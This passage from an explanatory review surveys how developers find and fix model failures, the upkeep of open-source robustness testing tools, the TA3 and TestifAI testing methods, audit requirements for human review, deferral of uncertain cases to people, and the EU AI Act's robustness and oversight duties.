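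In the interviews, people said what they would do with an imaginary model. They had no code to work with, no deadline and no manager who wanted to release the model. The differences between novices and experts are also tentative, because the groups were small and the paper labels at least four of the people it quotes with two different experience levels.

### Why research tools went unused

Researchers have published many tools for finding and correcting model failures, but the participants mentioned almost none of them. The main exceptions were saliency maps and TensorBoard, a common program for plotting a model's progress during training. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to developers not knowing about the tools or lacking time to look for them. No participant had taken a course that taught a method for handling failures.

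Some tools also did not suit the participants' work. Of the 18 participants, 17 discussed whether the model used sensible features, which research on testing machine-learning models largely leaves out. Some wanted a summary of the objects that appear across many images, or a way to search by text for a feature they already suspected. When the interviewers showed experienced participants an unfamiliar kind of explanation, only half could think of a use for it, so making tools better known would not be enough. Balayn and colleagues propose a shared library of good practice and a list of questions for developers to ask, such as whether the test data cover every situation that may arise in use.

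A developer may find a suitable tool that nobody maintains. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, 2026) examined 28 tools released on GitHub between 2016 and 2025. Most came from universities and tested deep-learning models against evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a trained model. Fewer supported language models or models that combine images and text.

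The researchers counted a project as active if somebody had changed its main code in the 180 days before 21 January 2026. Five projects were active, 22 were inactive, and the owners of the last one had closed it to further changes. The researchers estimated that half of such projects become inactive within about 3.4 years and only 30% stay active for five years. Popularity is a poor guide to whether a project is maintained. For example, CleverHans, a library of attacks, had more than 6,400 GitHub stars but was inactive.

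A tool that is no longer maintained may still work, and its unchanging code makes old tests easier to repeat. But the tool may not run with newer software, and it will lack attacks invented since its last update. A report that a model passed a robustness test is therefore hard to interpret unless it gives the tool's version and the date of the test.

### Steering an attack or predicting its result

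Jin and Chen (2024) argue in *TA3* that a program cannot search every possible attack, so an expert should direct the search towards likely weaknesses. Their tool uses the one-pixel attack, which tries to make an image classifier fail by changing a single pixel. The usual attack program looks for the pixel most likely to cause an error. TA3 instead generates many one-pixel attacks so that the user can study how the model responds to them.

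The user chooses the images and attack settings, or lets the program pick them at random, and then runs the model on the original and altered images. The results appear beside a diagram of the model, and the user decides what to try next. A user may find patterns that an overall success rate would not show, such as that one type of image is especially easy to attack or that most failures involve the same part of the model.

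The current version tests only decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions. A user can follow an altered image through the tree and see where its path splits from that of the original. Large neural networks have no path a person can follow like this, so much of the display would need to be redesigned for them.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) deals with changes that occur together. A system that detects road lanes may work in fog or with motion blur but fail when both occur. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. A person therefore chooses the changes and their levels of severity, and the program tests one or two changes at a time and predicts the results for larger combinations.

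One of the paper's examples changes an image's scale, contrast and blur, each at six levels from 0 (no change) to 5. This gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations.

| Changes applied together | Combinations | How TestifAI gets the result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | Test |
| One | 15 | Test |
| Two | 75 | Test |
| Three | 125 | Prediction |

The simplest way to predict the model's accuracy is to assume that the changes act independently. If the model is right on 90% of images after the change of scale, 80% after the change of contrast and 70% after the blur, it should be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% after all three. The tests on pairs show whether the assumption is reasonable. Accuracy after the changes of scale and contrast together should be 72%, and a result far from this means the two changes interact. In that case, the program can predict accuracy with a statistical model trained on the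 test results.

Arif and colleagues report that they estimated overall robustness on five image and language tasks with less than 7% error, using 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model. Overall robustness is an average across combinations of changes, so the prediction for any one combination could be much further off. A tester could use the predictions to choose the most worrying combinations and then run those tests in full. Somebody also needs to check that people can still recognise an image after several changes at once.

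### What a robustness audit should cover

TA3 and TestifAI produce test results. An auditor has to judge whether such results, together with other evidence, support a stated claim about the system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* sets out what any auditing method should cover, without prescribing particular tests.

The researchers, several of whom also carried out the GitHub study, screened 2,890 records, kept 74 papers and derived 43 requirements from them. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated every requirement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were 4 or 5. Two respondents pointed out that companies often depend on other firms' models, data and online services, which an auditor may not be able to inspect. The researchers added a 44th requirement to cover this, but nobody has rated it.

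According to these requirements, a robustness claim should name the system, the behaviour it must maintain, the conditions and the result that counts as acceptable. For example, evidence that a system can handle blurred images does not support a claim that it can handle fog. Auditors should also record what they could not examine, and repeat the assessment after important changes to the model, its data or its use.

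The requirement on human involvement, MR-9.1, covers when a person must review a result. The paper's examples are a failed robustness test, repeated unreliable results, and cases where continued operation could have serious consequences. Auditors should also specify whether the reviewer can only review the system, can intervene in it, or has final authority over it. Otherwise a company could describe a system as under human control when the person watching it cannot switch it off. A related requirement is to state who investigates a problem, who decides how to correct it, and who must be told.

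The invented entry below applies MR-9.1 to the room classifier from the interviews.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The classifier names the correct room in photographs that blind people take at home |
| Condition | Dim indoor light, ordinary phone cameras |
| Threshold | At least 90% correct on 500 new photographs |
| Result | 438 correct (87.6%), so the classifier fails |
| Reviewer | A mobility trainer for blind people who did not help build the classifier |
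| Evidence available to the reviewer | Photographs and answers, but not the training data |
| Reviewer's powers | May correct labels, require changes to the app or recommend against release |
| Final authority | The head of product safety, who alone may approve the release or stop the app |
| Next assessment | After retraining, or if users start to take a different kind of photograph |

The failed test triggers the review. If the photographs are independent, a classifier that is truly 90% accurate would score this low in only about one test in 20, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The trainer may decide that mistaking a dining room for a living room does little harm but missing a kitchen with a hot stove is dangerous, and ask for a separate threshold for kitchens. She has not seen the training data, so she cannot tell whether it caused the failure, and the company must ask somebody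 else to investigate. Photographs that are blurred as well as dim would need a separate entry.

### What the ratings can show

The survey measured whether practitioners consider the requirements relevant. The paper acknowledges that the survey did not test whether auditors who follow them find more failures or reach sounder conclusions. To test this, the paper proposes having several auditors apply the requirements to the same system and comparing their work with audits done without them.

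People also readily agree with statements such as "auditors should check data quality", and the paper notes that respondents may have favoured requirements that sound desirable. The researchers invited 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn, received 143 responses and kept 128. More than half of these respondents were aged 18 to 24. Two fifths had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness, and about as many had one to three years' experience. Only 42 said they had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Deloitte, which sells auditing services, provided some of the funding but, according to the paper, had no role in the research.

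MR-9.1 had the support of 81.25% of respondents, almost exactly the average. Support ranged from 71.9% for deciding whom to involve according to the risk they face to 88.3% for making audit tools compatible with a company's existing systems. Since a large majority supported even the lowest-rated item, the ratings are of little help to a company with limited time in choosing what to do first.

In written comments, several respondents asked that the amount of review and testing depend on the risk, so that a low-risk system would not need a full audit. Another warned that human oversight could turn into "rubber-stamping". The requirement to name a reviewer does not prevent this, because a company can appoint someone who approves everything.

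### Handing uncertain cases to a person

A system in use can also answer only the cases where it is confident enough and pass the rest to a person, which is known as deferral. The audit requirements include deferral as one possible remedy for unreliable outputs, along with others such as switching to a safer alternative. Under these requirements, auditors compare the system's behaviour with and without the remedy, because having one in place does not prove that it works.

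Suppose the room app passes a photograph to a sighted assistant whenever the classifier's confidence is below 80%, and the assistants are wrong on 2% of the photographs they receive. The table gives invented results for 1,000 photographs taken in dim light.

| Classifier's confidence | Photographs | Mistakes without assistants | Mistakes with assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% or higher | 800 | 44 | 44 |
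| Below 80% | 200 | 80 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 124 | 48 |

The error rate with deferral is:

share kept × classifier's error rate on those cases + share handed over × people's error rate

The overall error rate here is 0.8 × 5.5% + 0.2 × 2% = 4.8%, down from 12.4%. But the classifier was confident about 44 of the 48 remaining mistakes, so no assistant saw them. Such errors are sometimes called "unknown unknowns", and only six of the 18 developers whom Balayn and colleagues interviewed were concerned about them. A model that relies on a spurious feature may make many of them, because the feature can make it confident for the wrong reason. Training on people's votes could help, since Peterson and colleagues found that it made networks much less confident when they were wrong.

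Raising the confidence threshold would send more of these errors to the assistants, but also more photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. If conditions change, for example because users take darker photographs, the classifier's confidence may fall below the threshold so often that the assistants cannot keep up. Its confidence may also stay high while its accuracy falls, and then deferral would not catch the additional errors.

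The calculation also depends on how well people do on the cases they receive, which may be harder than average. If they see the system's answer first, they may simply accept it. In the study of children with fragile bones, radiologists agreed with one another more after they saw the tool's output, which could mean it helped them or they followed it. Deferring to a person is also of little use when nobody has time to answer, such as when a car must brake immediately.

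### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires robustness and human oversight in "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and tools for selecting job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and to perform consistently in all three respects. The companies that provide them are responsible for compliance, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

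Article 15 does not specify what score is "appropriate", so a provider has to choose the conditions, the measure and the threshold, as in the audit entry above. The audit requirements may help with this, but the paper that presents them does not systematically compare them with the Act's provisions.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it is not working properly, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

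These powers are close to those in MR-9.1, and they have the same weakness as deferral. The right to reverse an answer helps only if the person realises the answer is wrong, and a confident answer may show no sign of error. A company could test oversight by giving overseers a mixture of right and wrong outputs and counting how many of the wrong ones they reject.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The first were due to apply in August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety laws, such as medical devices.
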